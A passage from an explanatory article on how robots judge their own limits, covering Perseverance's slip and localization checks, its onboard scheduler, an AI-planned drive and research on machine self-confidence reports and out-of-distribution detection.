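If the wheels turn far enough to move the rover 10 metres but visual odometry measures 4 metres of progress, slip is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6, or 60%. A rover with a slip limit of 50% would stop. At 94% slip, the same 10 metres of wheel travel would move the rover 60 centimetres.

The rover measures slip from its own images, but engineers set the slip limit. In autumn 2024, the team raised the limit above 50% on Summerland Trail, a steep hill. It used "slip tables", as Maimone and colleagues call them, which made AutoNav fully usable at these higher limits, although many drives still ended early.

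The team expected an easy climb because Summerland Trail was only moderately steep, at 15 to 20 degrees in its lower part, and closely resembled ground that both Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed before. But the soil was much looser than it looked. The rover planners noticed exposed rocks on the northern side and hoped for better grip there. They got the rover to the rocks by driving it across the slope, backwards, or both at once, and from there it reached the top.

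On the 75 metres of bland ground described earlier, two drives in a row ended because visual odometry failed and the rover could not measure its slip. For the third drive, the planners replaced the rule that stops the rover after such failures with a looser one that required visual odometry to succeed only once every 20 metres.

The team chose 20 metres because, according to its design specifications, the rover can still free itself after its wheels have turned that far without moving it forward. The ground had also been firm on earlier drives, so the wheels were unlikely to dig in. Visual odometry kept failing for the first 26 metres, then recovered when the rover reached ground with more visible detail. In effect, the team had relied on their own judgement that the soil was safe instead of the rover's measurement. That was reasonable on ground where the rover had already driven, but the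 same judgement would have been wrong on Summerland Trail.

### Predicting slip before the wheels reach the ground

The slip check can stop a rover only after its wheels have begun to slip, which is sometimes too late. In spring 2009 Spirit was driving across ground that looked firm when its wheels broke through a crust into soft sand. One of its six wheels had stopped working years before, which made escape harder. Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* recounts that the rover stayed there through months of attempts to free it, until it lost power.

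Spirit's cameras could show the shape of the surface and the texture of the crust, but not how strong the crust was or what lay underneath. A height map of that spot could have been perfectly accurate and still given no warning, because the danger did not depend on height.

Researchers have tried to predict slip from images in a way that allows for such surprises. In 2023 Masafumi Endo, Genya Ishigami and colleagues proposed a method with two learned models. The first looks at an image and gives a probability for each type of terrain. The second predicts a range of possible slip for each type on a given slope. The method combines them as

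P(slip) = Σ P(terrain type) × P(slip | terrain type, slope),

where the sum runs over all the terrain types. A simpler planner would pick the most likely type and ignore the rest. The combined distribution keeps the less likely types, including the ones in which a rover gets stuck.

Suppose a rover can climb either a smooth slope or a rocky one. The first model rates the smooth slope as 90% likely to be firm soil, with 10% slip, and 10% likely to be loose sand, with 95% slip. The rocky slope reliably gives 30% slip. (In the real method each slip figure would be a range.)

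| | Smooth slope | Rocky slope |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely slip | 10% | 30% |
| Average slip | 18.5% | 30% |
| Average wheel travel needed to advance 10 m | 30 m | 14 m |
| Average slip in the worst 10% of cases | 95% | 30% |

The smooth slope looks better on the first two measures and much worse on the last two. To advance 10 metres at slip s, the wheels must turn through 10/(1 − s) metres, which is about 11 metres at 10% slip but 200 metres at 95%. Average slip does not reflect this steep increase. In practice, a rover would stop or get stuck long before its wheels had turned through 200 metres.

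The last row shows conditional value at risk, which is the average of only the worst cases. A planner that uses it will choose a somewhat slower route to avoid a small chance of disaster. Engineers still have to decide what share of cases to count as the worst. Averaging the worst 20% instead of the worst 10% lowers the figure for the smooth slope from 95% to 52.5%.

This kind of planning depends on accurate terrain probabilities. If the first model mistook a thin crust for firm soil and gave loose sand a probability of 1%, the average slip in the worst 10% of cases would be 18.5%. The planner would then choose the smooth slope, much as Spirit's operators trusted the crust. Summerland Trail would also have been a hard test, because it resembled ground that had caused no trouble before.

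Endo and colleagues later proposed a version that predicts the slip distribution directly and adjusts the prediction using slip measured during the drive. This should help on a long stretch of unusual soil, where slip over the first few metres helps predict slip over the rest. It would help much less with a hidden pocket of sand, because a wheel may already have sunk by the time the rover first measures slip there. Both versions were tested in simulation, so their accuracy on Mars is still unknown. Perseverance relies on human planners to route it around soft ground, and it stops if it measures too much slip.

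### How a small error becomes 35 metres

A rover on good ground may still have to stop because it doesn't know its position well enough. Mars has no GPS, so Perseverance tracks its position by adding up the movements that visual odometry measures between images. Each small error therefore carries over into every later estimate. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) reports an error of up to 35 metres on long drives.

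Errors that point in random directions partly cancel. If a rover makes 656 moves of one metre with a random error of 5 centimetres each, the total error will typically be about 0.05 × √656 ≈ 1.3 metres. Errors in the same direction add up, so a rover whose estimated heading is wrong by 3 degrees throughout a 656-metre drive will end up 34 metres to one side of where it should be. Perseverance can correct its heading during a drive by sighting the Sun, but this does not remove the position error it has already built up.

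Verma, Nash and colleagues' *Enabling Long & Precise Drives for The Perseverance Mars Rover* describes a real drive of almost exactly that length. The rover covered 655.8 metres over three Martian days on a single set of instructions. Its position uncertainty (its estimate of how far off its calculated position might be) grew from zero to 32.92 metres, about 5% of the distance driven.

Uncertainty about the rover's position matters because human planners mark safe "keep in" zones and dangerous "keep out" zones on a map made from orbit, and the rover must obey them. As the uncertainty grows, the software shrinks the "keep in" zones and enlarges the "keep out" zones, so that the rover stays safe even if its position estimate is somewhat off.

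Suppose the only way forward is a 50-metre gap between two dangerous areas, and the software moves the edge of each area outwards by the full uncertainty. An uncertainty of 10 metres leaves a gap of 30 metres, but an uncertainty of 25 metres closes it, and the rover must stop even if it is in the middle of the gap. An uncertainty of 32.92 metres would close any gap narrower than about 66 metres.

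Until 2026, only people on Earth could correct the rover's estimate of its position. The rover sent home a panorama, mapping specialists matched it to the orbital map, and the team sent back the correct position with the next instructions. JPL says this could take a day or more. The delay mattered more as AutoNav improved. Earlier rovers typically drove only tens of metres a day with autonomous navigation, so their errors stayed small between corrections. Perseverance could cover hundreds of metres. By September 2023 it had driven up to 699.9 metres without human review, but no plan for driving without review had lasted more than three Martian days.

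### Matching a panorama to a map from orbit

Mars Global Localization lets the rover match its images to an orbital map itself. The mission first used it in regular operations on 2 February 2026, after an autonomous drive of 159 metres. The rover took five pairs of stereo images all around it. The software used the distances in these images to redraw the scene as if from above, then searched for the best fit on the map, which was stored on board and had one pixel for every 50 centimetres of ground.

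Brightness alone is a poor basis for matching the rover's pictures to the orbiter's, because the two use different cameras and photograph the ground at different times and in different light. The matching program uses a modified form of the census transform. In the standard form, the software compares each pixel with its neighbours and records only which are darker. If a pixel has a brightness of 100 and its neighbours have 80, 120 and 90, the record is "darker, lighter, darker". In light half as strong, the values become 50, 40, 60 and 45, but the record stays the same. The software can then compare the two pictures by counting the records that differ. Moving shadows can still change the records.

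According to JPL, the method takes about two minutes and locates the rover to within about 25 centimetres, half the width of a map pixel. In tests on data from 264 earlier stops, it found the correct position every time.

That record is still consistent with a true error rate of about 1%, and it comes only from ground that Perseverance had already crossed. A plain with few distinct rocks or ripples might have several places that match almost equally well.

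A wrong match would be more dangerous than no match. When a rover's position is uncertain by up to 30 metres, its software enlarges the zones the rover must avoid. After a match, the software reduces the uncertainty and shrinks the zones to nearly their original size. If the match were wrong by 30 metres, the rover could drive into a dangerous area while every position check showed that it was safe.

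The main safeguard JPL describes is to run the program more than once and have one of the rover's main computers compare the results. The program needs this check because it runs on a commercial processor, originally installed to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. That processor is much faster than the main computers, but its memory lacks their radiation protection. During testing, repeated runs on identical images gave positions that differed by about a millimetre. Maimone and colleagues traced the problem to at least 46 memory cells that could not reliably hold their contents, and the team wrote software to stop the program from using them.

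At first, the rover could accept a position only if two runs gave identical answers. The team later allowed the answers to differ by up to about 10 centimetres, in case other memory cells failed during a run. On 2 February the first attempt stopped with a memory error. The next two gave identical answers, so the rover accepted the position. When it repeated the process two weeks later, it needed only two runs.

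Running the program several times protects against faulty memory but does little to catch a mistaken match between two similar places, because the program will usually make the same mistake when given the same images. The evidence that it avoids such mistakes comes mainly from the 264 earlier stops. An independent check, such as comparing the match with the position from odometry, can catch a match far outside the expected area but not one to a similar patch of ground nearby.

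Uncertainty about its position no longer limits how far the rover can drive without contacting Earth. JPL's claim that it can now be sent "potentially unlimited distances" is true only in that sense, because the rover still needs a stored map of the area, has to find passable ground, and can drive only while it has enough time and energy.

### Rescheduling the day

A rover's day on Mars rarely goes exactly to plan. A camera may finish early, a motor may take longer to warm up, or the battery may hold more charge than expected. When engineers fix every start time in advance, they have to leave extra time for delays, so on most days the rover spends some time waiting.

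*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) explains that Perseverance uses more power than it gains whenever it is awake, even when it is only waiting, so it naps through the day. It must also warm its motors before moving its wheels or arm, which takes more energy in the cold morning than in the afternoon. Data from Curiosity had already shown that cautious estimates of this heating time caused idle time.

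Since 5 October 2023, a program called On Board Planner has been able to change the rover's schedule on Mars. The team sends a list of activities with their expected durations, allowed start times and required resources. The program tracks the battery, the heating and the data produced, and decides when the rover should work, heat its motors or sleep.

Suppose the plan allows an hour for taking images from 10:00, but the rover finishes in 40 minutes. Under the old system, it would stay awake until 11:00 and then start its next activity. On Board Planner can start that activity as soon as the necessary parts are warm, or let the rover sleep sooner. If the images take 75 minutes instead, the program can delay the drive, as long as the drive can still begin before its latest permitted start time.

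The program makes a new schedule at regular intervals, and also when a plan begins, the rover wakes, an activity fails, or an activity finishes much earlier or later than expected. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports an average of 16 revisions a day.

To save computation, the program schedules activities one at a time and does not move those already placed. It can therefore miss a better arrangement. For instance, it might put a short activity in the middle of the only gap long enough for a drive, leaving no room for the drive. Operators reduce this risk by paying attention to the order in which the program processes the activities.

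On Board Planner measures how long activities have taken, but it does not estimate the probability that the rest of the day will go to plan. Engineers instead protect important activities with fixed rules. For example, if a drive must start by a certain time, they can set a cut-off for the activity before it. Chien notes that modelling the risk of activities running long could warn operators when a plan is fragile.

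The engineers built a model to predict how long the scheduling program would take to run. The rover could have used these predictions to adjust how long it keeps the existing schedule fixed while it calculates a new one. The engineers decided that the gain did not justify the extra complexity and testing, so they used a fixed period. Engineers must test any software a robot uses to assess itself, and a simple limit may be good enough.

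Testing was hard even without that model, since a small delay in the morning can change the whole afternoon's schedule. The team could not test every possible day, so it proved that the scheduling program always finishes, tested its functions separately, and converted plans that had already run on Mars into the new format. It then ran three short trials on the rover before full use began.

By late September 2025 the program had run 384 plans covering 656 Martian days, and no fault had forced the team back to the old system. There is weaker but encouraging evidence that it increased the rover's output. The team can mark some activities as optional, and the rover performs them only if it has time and energy to spare. In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, 96% of these activities succeeded, adding about 7.7% to the other activities. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission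 planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a later estimate that the software raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%.

Counting activities is an imperfect measure of scientific value, since a weather reading counts as much as a rock sample. There was also no second Perseverance running the old system over the same ground for comparison. Some improvement is still credible, because the program uses time and energy that the old schedules would often have wasted. Chien considers the saved energy more valuable than the optional activities, because a rover that ends the day with more charge needs fewer days set aside for recharging and finishes its main work sooner.

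### Routes planned by AI on Earth

In December 2025 the mission also tested generative AI for planning routes. A Claude model from Anthropic analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced the waypoints that human planners normally choose. The two drives covered 210 and 246 metres (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*).

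This planning took place on Earth. Engineers ran the commands through a detailed simulation of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars. *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI* (Kuthunur, 2026) reports that Perseverance still compared alternative paths between the waypoints during the second drive. The AI model did not measure slip, track the rover's position or decide when to stop.

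The demonstration was more about reducing the planners' workload than about the rover knowing its own limits. Engineers estimated that the method could halve the time it takes to plan a route. Two successful drives are too few to show whether the model chooses safe waypoints as reliably as people do, especially since engineers checked both routes first. The model also works from orbital images, which show the surface but not the strength of the soil beneath it, so it could miss the kind of weak soil that trapped Spirit.

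## Estimating the chance of finishing a task and telling people about it

Perseverance checks its tilt, slip and position against separate limits, but it does not estimate its chance of finishing a drive. Someone deciding whether to send a robot on a task needs an estimate for the whole task that they can understand without knowing the robot's software. Engineers at the University of Colorado Boulder and elsewhere have developed a way to make such estimates, called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of it.

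The main example is a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. The truck plans its route with a Markov decision process. It gains points for reaching its destination, loses points for every step on the road, and loses many more if the gang catches it. A human supervisor doesn't know how the software works but has to approve or cancel each delivery.

### Five parts of one estimate

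The framework is "factorized" because it rates several parts of the robot's decision-making separately.

| Factor | What it asks | Has anyone computed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | If the robot follows its plan, are the likely results good enough? | Yes |
| Solver quality | Is the planning program good enough for this task? | Yes |
| Model quality | Does the robot's model of the world match what really happens? | Yes, in a version from 2023–24 |
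| Alignment quality | Did the system turn the user's wishes into the right goals? | No general method yet |
| Past experience | What do earlier attempts at similar tasks suggest? | No general method yet |

Outcome assessment is the easiest to compute because simulated results are numbers, which the software can compare with a standard. Alignment quality is much harder to compute. For instance, if the truck's model doesn't include damage to the cargo, the truck could get a high score for a fast route over potholes that ruins the doughnuts. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that existing methods for learning people's preferences could help check whether a model ranks results as the user would, but they know of no technique for checking whether the model includes everything the user cares about.

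Past experience could cover things the model leaves out. If fuel became expensive, the gang might stop chasing trucks and wait in ambush instead. Another truck's records could reveal the change, even though the first truck's model was still based on a chase.

The researchers have not decided how to combine the five ratings. They suggest either showing all five or reporting only the lowest. An average would be a poor choice because one serious weakness can ruin a task even if the other four ratings are high.

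### From simulated runs to a score

To compute outcome assessment, the software first simulates the robot's plan many times. Chance events differ from run to run, so the results vary. A result, z, can be total points or another measure, such as delivery time, as long as the software can rank results from worse to better. A person then chooses z*, the worst acceptable result.

The software next calculates two averages over all the runs:

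U = average of max(z − z*, 0)

L = average of max(z* − z, 0)

U measures how far results exceed the standard, counting zero for runs that fall short. L measures how far they fall short, counting zero for the rest. In finance, where the idea comes from, these are the upper and lower partial moments. The score is

outcome assessment = (Uᵏ − Lᵏ) / (Uᵏ + Lᵏ),

where k sets how sharply the score changes when U and L are nearly equal. With k = 1, the score is simply (U − L)/(U + L). It runs from −1, when every run falls short, to 1, when none does.

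Suppose ten simulated deliveries earn 70, 60, 60, 50, 50, 40, 40, 30, 10 and −30 points, and the supervisor will accept 20. Eight runs beat the standard by a total of 240 points, so U = 24. The other two miss it by 10 and 50 points, so L = 6. The score is (24 − 6)/(24 + 6) = 0.6. If the supervisor demands 40 points from the same robot and plan, U falls to 9, L rises to 11, and the score drops to −0.1.

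Outcome assessment measures both how often gains and losses occur and how large they are. The average return and the share of acceptable runs are simpler measures, but the average can hide a few terrible results among many good ones, and the share doesn't show how bad the failures are. In one of the paper's examples, a robot is equally likely to beat the standard by 25 points or miss it by 5. Its outcome assessment score is about 0.67, although its chance of an acceptable result is only 50%.

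The score is therefore not a probability, and very different risks can produce the same score:

| Possible results, measured from the standard | Chance of an acceptable result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of +1, 20% chance of −1 | 80% | 0.6 |
| 99% chance of +4, 1% chance of −99 | 99% | 0.6 |
| 1% chance of +396, 99% chance of −1 | 1% | 0.6 |

A supervisor would probably treat these three tasks very differently. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest other versions of the formula, including one that gives large margins more weight and one that ignores margins and only counts acceptable and unacceptable runs. With k = 1, the second version's score equals 2p − 1, where p is the share of acceptable runs, so a score of 0.6 always means an 80% chance. This version would suit the ask-or-act rule described earlier, which needs a probability.

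The number of simulations matters too. If a plan has a 5% chance of disaster, ten simulations will include no disaster about 60% of the time, and the robot may then get a perfect score of 1. With a hundred simulations, this happens less than 1% of the time.

Israelsen and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated deliveries on each of three road maps. On the first map, the truck could not escape the gang, and its score was −1. The second had a few ways through, but the score was still negative. The third had several escape routes, which made the score positive. The truck used the best possible plan on every map, so the differences came from the roads and starting positions.

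### When the planning program is the weak point

A low outcome score can also come from a bad plan. The researchers stopped the planning program before it had finished its calculations for the third map, the easiest one. Every simulated run then ended with a negative point total, and the score fell to −1. This was a correct prediction for that plan, but a supervisor might wrongly conclude that the roads were too dangerous, when the truck actually needed more computing time.

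Solver quality helps separate these two causes. It compares the results of the robot's own planning program with those of a slower, trusted one. The robot can't run the trusted program during a delivery, so engineers run it in advance on many practice tasks. They then train a model to predict how well the trusted program would do on a new task. For the doughnut truck, they used 341 randomly generated road networks. The score runs from 0 to 2, where 1 means the two programs do equally well.

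In two tests, the researchers directly compared planning programs that looked different numbers of steps ahead, without using the trained model. On a network of 13 junctions, looking six steps ahead worked about as well as looking nine. On one with 45 junctions, looking seven or ten steps ahead was far worse than looking 25 steps ahead, as the trusted program did. A program that looked one step ahead scored 0.83, better than those that looked between 4 and 19 steps ahead. The researchers suspect that the programs in that range looked far enough ahead to make the truck hesitate, which lost it points for loitering.

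### Reassessing when something unexpected happens

An estimate made before departure can soon go out of date, but repeating it constantly takes a lot of computing time. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, proposed repeating it only when the robot's observations differ from its predictions. The same three researchers tested this on a real robot in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024), where each full outcome assessment took about 46 seconds and a check for unexpected observations took 0.003 seconds.

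The quick check uses simulations the software has already run, which give a range of places where the robot might be at each moment. The software calculates a surprise index, which is the total probability of all observations less likely than the actual one. An index near 1 means the observation was close to the prediction, and an index near 0 means it was very unexpected.

Suppose the simulations predict that after ten seconds the robot will be 5 metres along a corridor, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The surprise index is about 0.32 if the robot is at 4.5 metres and about 0.03 if it is at 3.9 metres. With a threshold of 0.05, only the second reading would trigger a new assessment.

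Designers choose which quantities to monitor, and the lowest surprise index among them becomes the model-quality score. When this score falls below the threshold, the software adds any newly detected obstacles to its model, runs new simulations from the robot's current position and reports a new outcome score. Some of these reassessments will be unnecessary, because even with a perfect model, about 5% of readings of a single quantity will fall below a threshold of 0.05 by chance.

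In the 2023 experiment, a simulated robot had to deliver cargo to any one of three destinations on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Hitting too many craters would disable it, and dust made its movements unreliable. It could see ten squares in every direction. The craters and dust stayed where the robot's map showed them in half the tests, but in the other half they moved at time step 10, and the robot had to discover their new positions.

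The researchers compared three ways of choosing a destination, with 100 delivery attempts for each method in each environment:

| Method | How the robot chose | When obstacles stayed put | When obstacles moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Picked a destination at random and kept to it | Fewest deliveries | Fewer deliveries than the event-triggered method |
| Single assessment | Picked the destination with the best outcome score before leaving | More than random choice | Fewer deliveries than the event-triggered method |
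| Event-triggered assessment | Did the same, but reassessed when it saw an unexpected number of craters or dust zones | More than random choice, about the same as a single assessment | Most deliveries |

The event-triggered method did better than random choice in both environments and better than a single assessment when the obstacles moved, and these differences were statistically significant. The published test statistics imply that the choice of method explained about 23% of the variation in results in each environment. The robot used its own scores to choose where to go, so the results show that the scores can improve a robot's decisions. No people took part in the experiment, so it did not test whether people can use the scores.

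In a second test, the researchers checked whether the robot's confidence would follow changes in difficulty. They added obstacles and later removed them in 100 runs, and did the reverse in another 100. Average confidence fell when the task became harder and rose when it became easier. The rise matters because a robot that can only lower its confidence might keep asking for help after the danger has passed.

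In 2024 the team tested the model-quality score with a small wheeled robot in a 4-by-10-metre space. The robot drove over sandbags that were in its model, over sandbags that were not, and towards a cardboard box that appeared in its path. The team ran similar tests in simulation, with 20 runs for each condition.

| Condition | Average model-quality score, simulated robot | Average model-quality score, real robot |
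|---|---|---|
| Rough ground included in the model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Unexpected barrier | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The real robot's score fell when it should have, but much less than in simulation. This may be because the sandbags disturbed the robot less than the simulated rough ground did. A warning threshold that works well in simulation could therefore miss problems on a real robot.

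### Checking the robot's assumptions

A robot can also check directly whether the conditions its software relies on still hold. Alvika Gautam, Jacob Crandall, Michael Goodrich and their colleagues call this assumption-alignment tracking. Israelsen and colleagues describe it as a set of yes-or-no checks that the robot runs while it works. For a delivery robot, these might test whether the wheels move as commanded, whether the camera has a clear view and whether the corridor matches the map.

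Such checks have a practical advantage over a general surprise index because they can identify the cause of the problem. "The left wheel is slipping" is more useful to a helper than "the robot is not where it should be". A check can also warn of a problem before the robot's movement changes, for example if the camera lens starts to fog up.

Israelsen and colleagues raise several objections to relying on such checks. A complex robot depends on so many assumptions that checking them all could take more computing power than the planning itself. Designers can't know in advance which assumptions will matter most. And a broken assumption may make failure only slightly more likely. If the gang's motorcycles broke down, for example, the doughnut truck might succeed even though some of its other assumptions had failed.

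Conlon and colleagues add that monitoring assumptions shows the robot's present condition but does not predict whether it will finish its task. A fogged camera may be disastrous at the start of a winding route but harmless two metres from the end of a straight one. To estimate its chance of success after such a warning, the robot needs either records of earlier tasks with the same fault or a new simulation that includes the fault.

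Engineers can therefore combine the two approaches, writing direct checks for the few assumptions that matter most and using the surprise index to catch some of the problems they did not list. Perseverance already does something like a direct check when it measures slip, because its route planning assumes that the wheels will grip the ground.

### Do confidence reports help people?

The largest of the Colorado group's user studies, from 2019, used the doughnut-truck game. Israelsen recruited 255 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) reports that each participant decided whether to send the truck on each of 40 randomly assigned deliveries. Some saw an outcome assessment, some a solver-quality rating, some both, and the control group neither. The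 software converted the scores into points on a simple rating scale.

Participants lost a lot of points if they approved a delivery and the gang caught the truck, but only a few if they cancelled. People who saw confidence reports earned clearly higher scores. The reports also raised how much participants said they trusted the truck, though less strongly, and barely changed how long they took to decide. Israelsen and colleagues report that the group shown both ratings performed best.

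They interpret the small increase in trust as a good sign, because the deliveries were difficult and the truck often failed, so a large increase would have been unjustified. This is plausible, but trust would also have risen only slightly if the reports had little effect on it. The change in people's decisions is stronger evidence that the reports were useful.

A second study, *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), gave 155 online participants more control. They guided a simulated robot across a grid with obstacles, debris and craters. At any time, they could let the robot drive, steer it themselves or abandon the task.

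Each report appeared before the task as a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". Some participants saw informed reports, which the software based on 100 simulated runs, and others saw ratings chosen at random. Every participant also did some tasks without a report. Separately, the researchers gave some participants a robot that followed its plan and others a robot that moved at random about half the time.

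Each task began with a bonus of five points. A failure lost all five, giving up lost three, and each manual move lost a tenth of a point. Giving up therefore left two points, so if the robot's chance of success was below 40%, giving up was better than letting it drive. Someone who steered safely to the goal in 20 moves kept three points.

| Comparison | Effect on failures | Effect on reported trust |
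|---|---|---|
| Informed reports instead of no reports | Significantly fewer | Slightly higher, but not statistically significant |
| Robot that followed its plan instead of one that often moved at random | Significantly fewer, with a larger effect | Much higher |

Participants also gave up more often when they had a report. Some of the reduction in failures may therefore have come from people abandoning difficult tasks, which was sensible under the bonus rules when the robot was likely to fail. The study's summary mentions small increases in trust, but these could be due to chance. If the reports had no effect on trust, differences at least this large would still occur about 6% of the time for trust in the robot's capability and 25% of the time for trust in its reliability.

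Participants took over more of the driving after a "bad" or "very bad" report and left more of it to the robot after a "good" one. But they tended to follow the ratings even when these were random. This is the study's most worrying result, because it suggests that a robot with poor self-assessment could lead people to rely on it at the wrong time. The researchers did not include the random reports in their main test of failures, so the study doesn't establish whether inaccurate reports are worse than none.

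The informed reports may also be flawed. The paper describes simulating the robot's normal plan and mentions no separate simulations for the robot that often moved at random. If the team used the normal plan for both robots, the reports for the random one were too confident.

The 2024 work on the real wheeled robot included a demonstration in which Conlon himself acted as the human supervisor. In each of ten runs, the robot stopped in front of a cardboard box, reassessed its chances and reported "very bad confidence". Conlon steered it around the box and handed back control. The robot then reported "very good confidence" and finished the route. Israelsen and colleagues list this work among studies with human participants, but it shows only that the system works as designed when the supervisor knows it well. The robot also stopped before it issued its report, so a supervisor might have noticed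 that it needed help even without the report.

### When the simulation itself is wrong

The main objection to outcome assessment is that a simulation based on a wrong model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Suppose a robot gains 50 points if it succeeds and loses 100 if it falls into a crater, and that any result above zero is acceptable. If its model gives a 2% chance of a fall, its score is (49 − 2)/(49 + 2) ≈ 0.92. If the true chance is 30%, the score should be (35 − 30)/(35 + 30) ≈ 0.08. Running a million simulations instead of a hundred would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error in the model.

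The delivery experiment only partly tested this problem. Conlon and colleagues gave the robot's model the same rules of movement as the simulated world. Only its obstacle map became outdated, and the robot could correct the map by looking around. A real robot's model may also be wrong about how its wheels behave on a surface, and adding an obstacle to a map can't correct that error.

In the 2024 work, the team tested how often the robot should reassess itself. Estimates became more accurate when a higher threshold triggered more assessments. But the team measured accuracy by comparing the estimates with those from a robot that ran the same kind of simulation at every step. This comparison measures how much accuracy the robot loses by reassessing less often, but not how well any of the estimates match its real success rate.

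The model-quality score helps reveal errors in the robot's model because it compares predictions with real observations. When the wheeled robot crossed sandbags that were missing from its model, its movements no longer matched the predictions and the score fell. But a new simulation will repeat the error unless the robot also works out what is wrong and corrects its model.

For example, suppose a robot has 60 seconds to travel 40 metres and its model assumes a speed of 1 metre per second. After the first 10 metres, an undetected soft surface cuts its speed in half. At 20 seconds, the robot has covered 15 metres instead of 20, which triggers a reassessment. The new simulation still assumes normal speed for the remaining 25 metres, so it predicts an arrival at 45 seconds, but at half speed the robot will arrive at 70 seconds. If it keeps reassessing with the same model, it won't predict a late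 arrival until more than 50 seconds have passed.

If the model-quality score stays low after another simulation, the robot should therefore treat its outcome score as unreliable and slow down or ask for help. Israelsen and colleagues partly support this, arguing that a person should trust the outcome score only when the model-quality and solver-quality scores are also good. The display in the 2024 demonstration showed model quality beside the outcome score, which would let a supervisor compare the two.

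The robot still can't detect some dangers in time. If a rover drove onto a weak crust like the one that trapped Spirit, a surprise index based on position would, like Perseverance's slip check, give no warning until the wheels were already sinking. The index would also miss problems in anything the designers hadn't chosen to monitor, such as an overheating motor that had not yet affected the robot's speed.

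The width of the predictions also matters. If a model predicts a very narrow range of positions, harmless differences will trigger constant reassessments, but if the range is too wide, the robot may miss serious problems. In the test of different thresholds, the researchers set a minimum spread of about 1 metre to prevent false precision. With that spread and a threshold of 0.05, a robot would have to be about 2 metres from its expected position to trigger the check, in a space only 4 metres wide.

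The best way to check the estimates is to compare them with what real robots achieve. Israelsen and colleagues recommend the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of success and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a robot predicts a 90% chance of success for each of ten tasks. If nine succeed, its Brier score is 0.09. If only six succeed, its score is 0.33, whereas predicting 60% each time would have scored 0.24.

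DARPA's competency programme similarly required its research teams to measure whether their systems predicted performance accurately and whether the robots then maintained the performance they had reported. The teams also had to show that a system covered all the influences on competence and correctly judged the effect of each.

Measuring performance this way is easiest for a robot that often repeats similar tasks. A warehouse robot could complete thousands of trips in a month, enough to show that trips it gave a 90% chance of success succeeded only 70% of the time. The same error will take much longer to detect in a rover that rarely meets the same kind of slope twice, and the first clear sign of it could be the loss of the rover.

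## Recognising situations the robot was not prepared for

A simulation covers only the risks in its model, and a record of past errors covers only conditions the robot has already met. A robot therefore also needs to recognise out-of-distribution inputs, which are sensor readings or situations unlike those that engineers used to train or test the system.

Fog on a camera lens changes the image itself, but a robot can also be unprepared for a situation when the image is clear. If a truck is carrying traffic lights to a building site, a driverless car's software can label the lights correctly even though they don't control any traffic. A robot arm that has learned to put cups on a shelf may grip one slightly too low and carry on. The cup slowly slips, but each individual image still looks like those from training.

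| Situation | Appearance of the image | Meaning of the scene | Progress of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog on the lens | Unusual | Ordinary | Ordinary at first |
| Truck carrying traffic lights | Ordinary | Unusual | Ordinary at first |
| Slipping cup | Ordinary | Ordinary | Unusual |

A detector that checks only one of these columns will miss problems that show up in another, and may also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) contrasts research on how unfamiliar data affect a learned model in isolation with roboticists' main concern, which is how competent the whole robot is under those conditions. Fog on a rear camera may stop that camera's object detector from working without affecting a car driving forwards. In the truck example, the car may brake for a light that means nothing even if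 every component does its own job correctly.

### Measuring distance from the training data

A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, before it produces an answer. Engineers can store the features of the training images and measure how far each new image lies from them. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, d, which allows for features that normally vary together:

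d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the new image's list of features, μ is the average over the training images, and Σ records how much each feature varies and how closely it follows the others.

Suppose a detector uses two features, brightness and contrast, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the training images they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A bright image with high contrast has the values 2 and 2, and a bright, foggy one has 2 and −2. Both are the same straight-line distance from the average, but d² is about 4 for the first and 80 for the second. If the features follow a bell curve, only 1% of normal images have a d² above 9.2, so a detector with that threshold would accept the first image and flag the second.

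The formula works badly when the training images form separate groups. If half come from bright days and half from dark nights, the average lies between the two groups, where there may be no training images. The formula then rates an odd image near that average as typical. Measuring the distance to the nearest few stored images avoids this problem but takes more memory and search time.

Another approach is to train a model to estimate how probable an image is and flag the improbable ones. But in 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on. Smooth, simple images can get high probabilities just because they are simple, so researchers often estimate the density of a network's features instead of the raw image.

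Even then, the detector can use only the information that the network's features retain. A network trained to find lane markings may not encode whether a traffic light is on a pole or a truck, because that information doesn't help with its task.

False alarms add up quickly. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them raises 360 false alarms an hour. Waiting for five flagged images in a row prevents many false alarms caused by brief glitches, but delays the warning by about half a second. It doesn't help when something unfamiliar but harmless stays in view, such as a lorry with an unusual paint job.

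### Asking a language model about the scene

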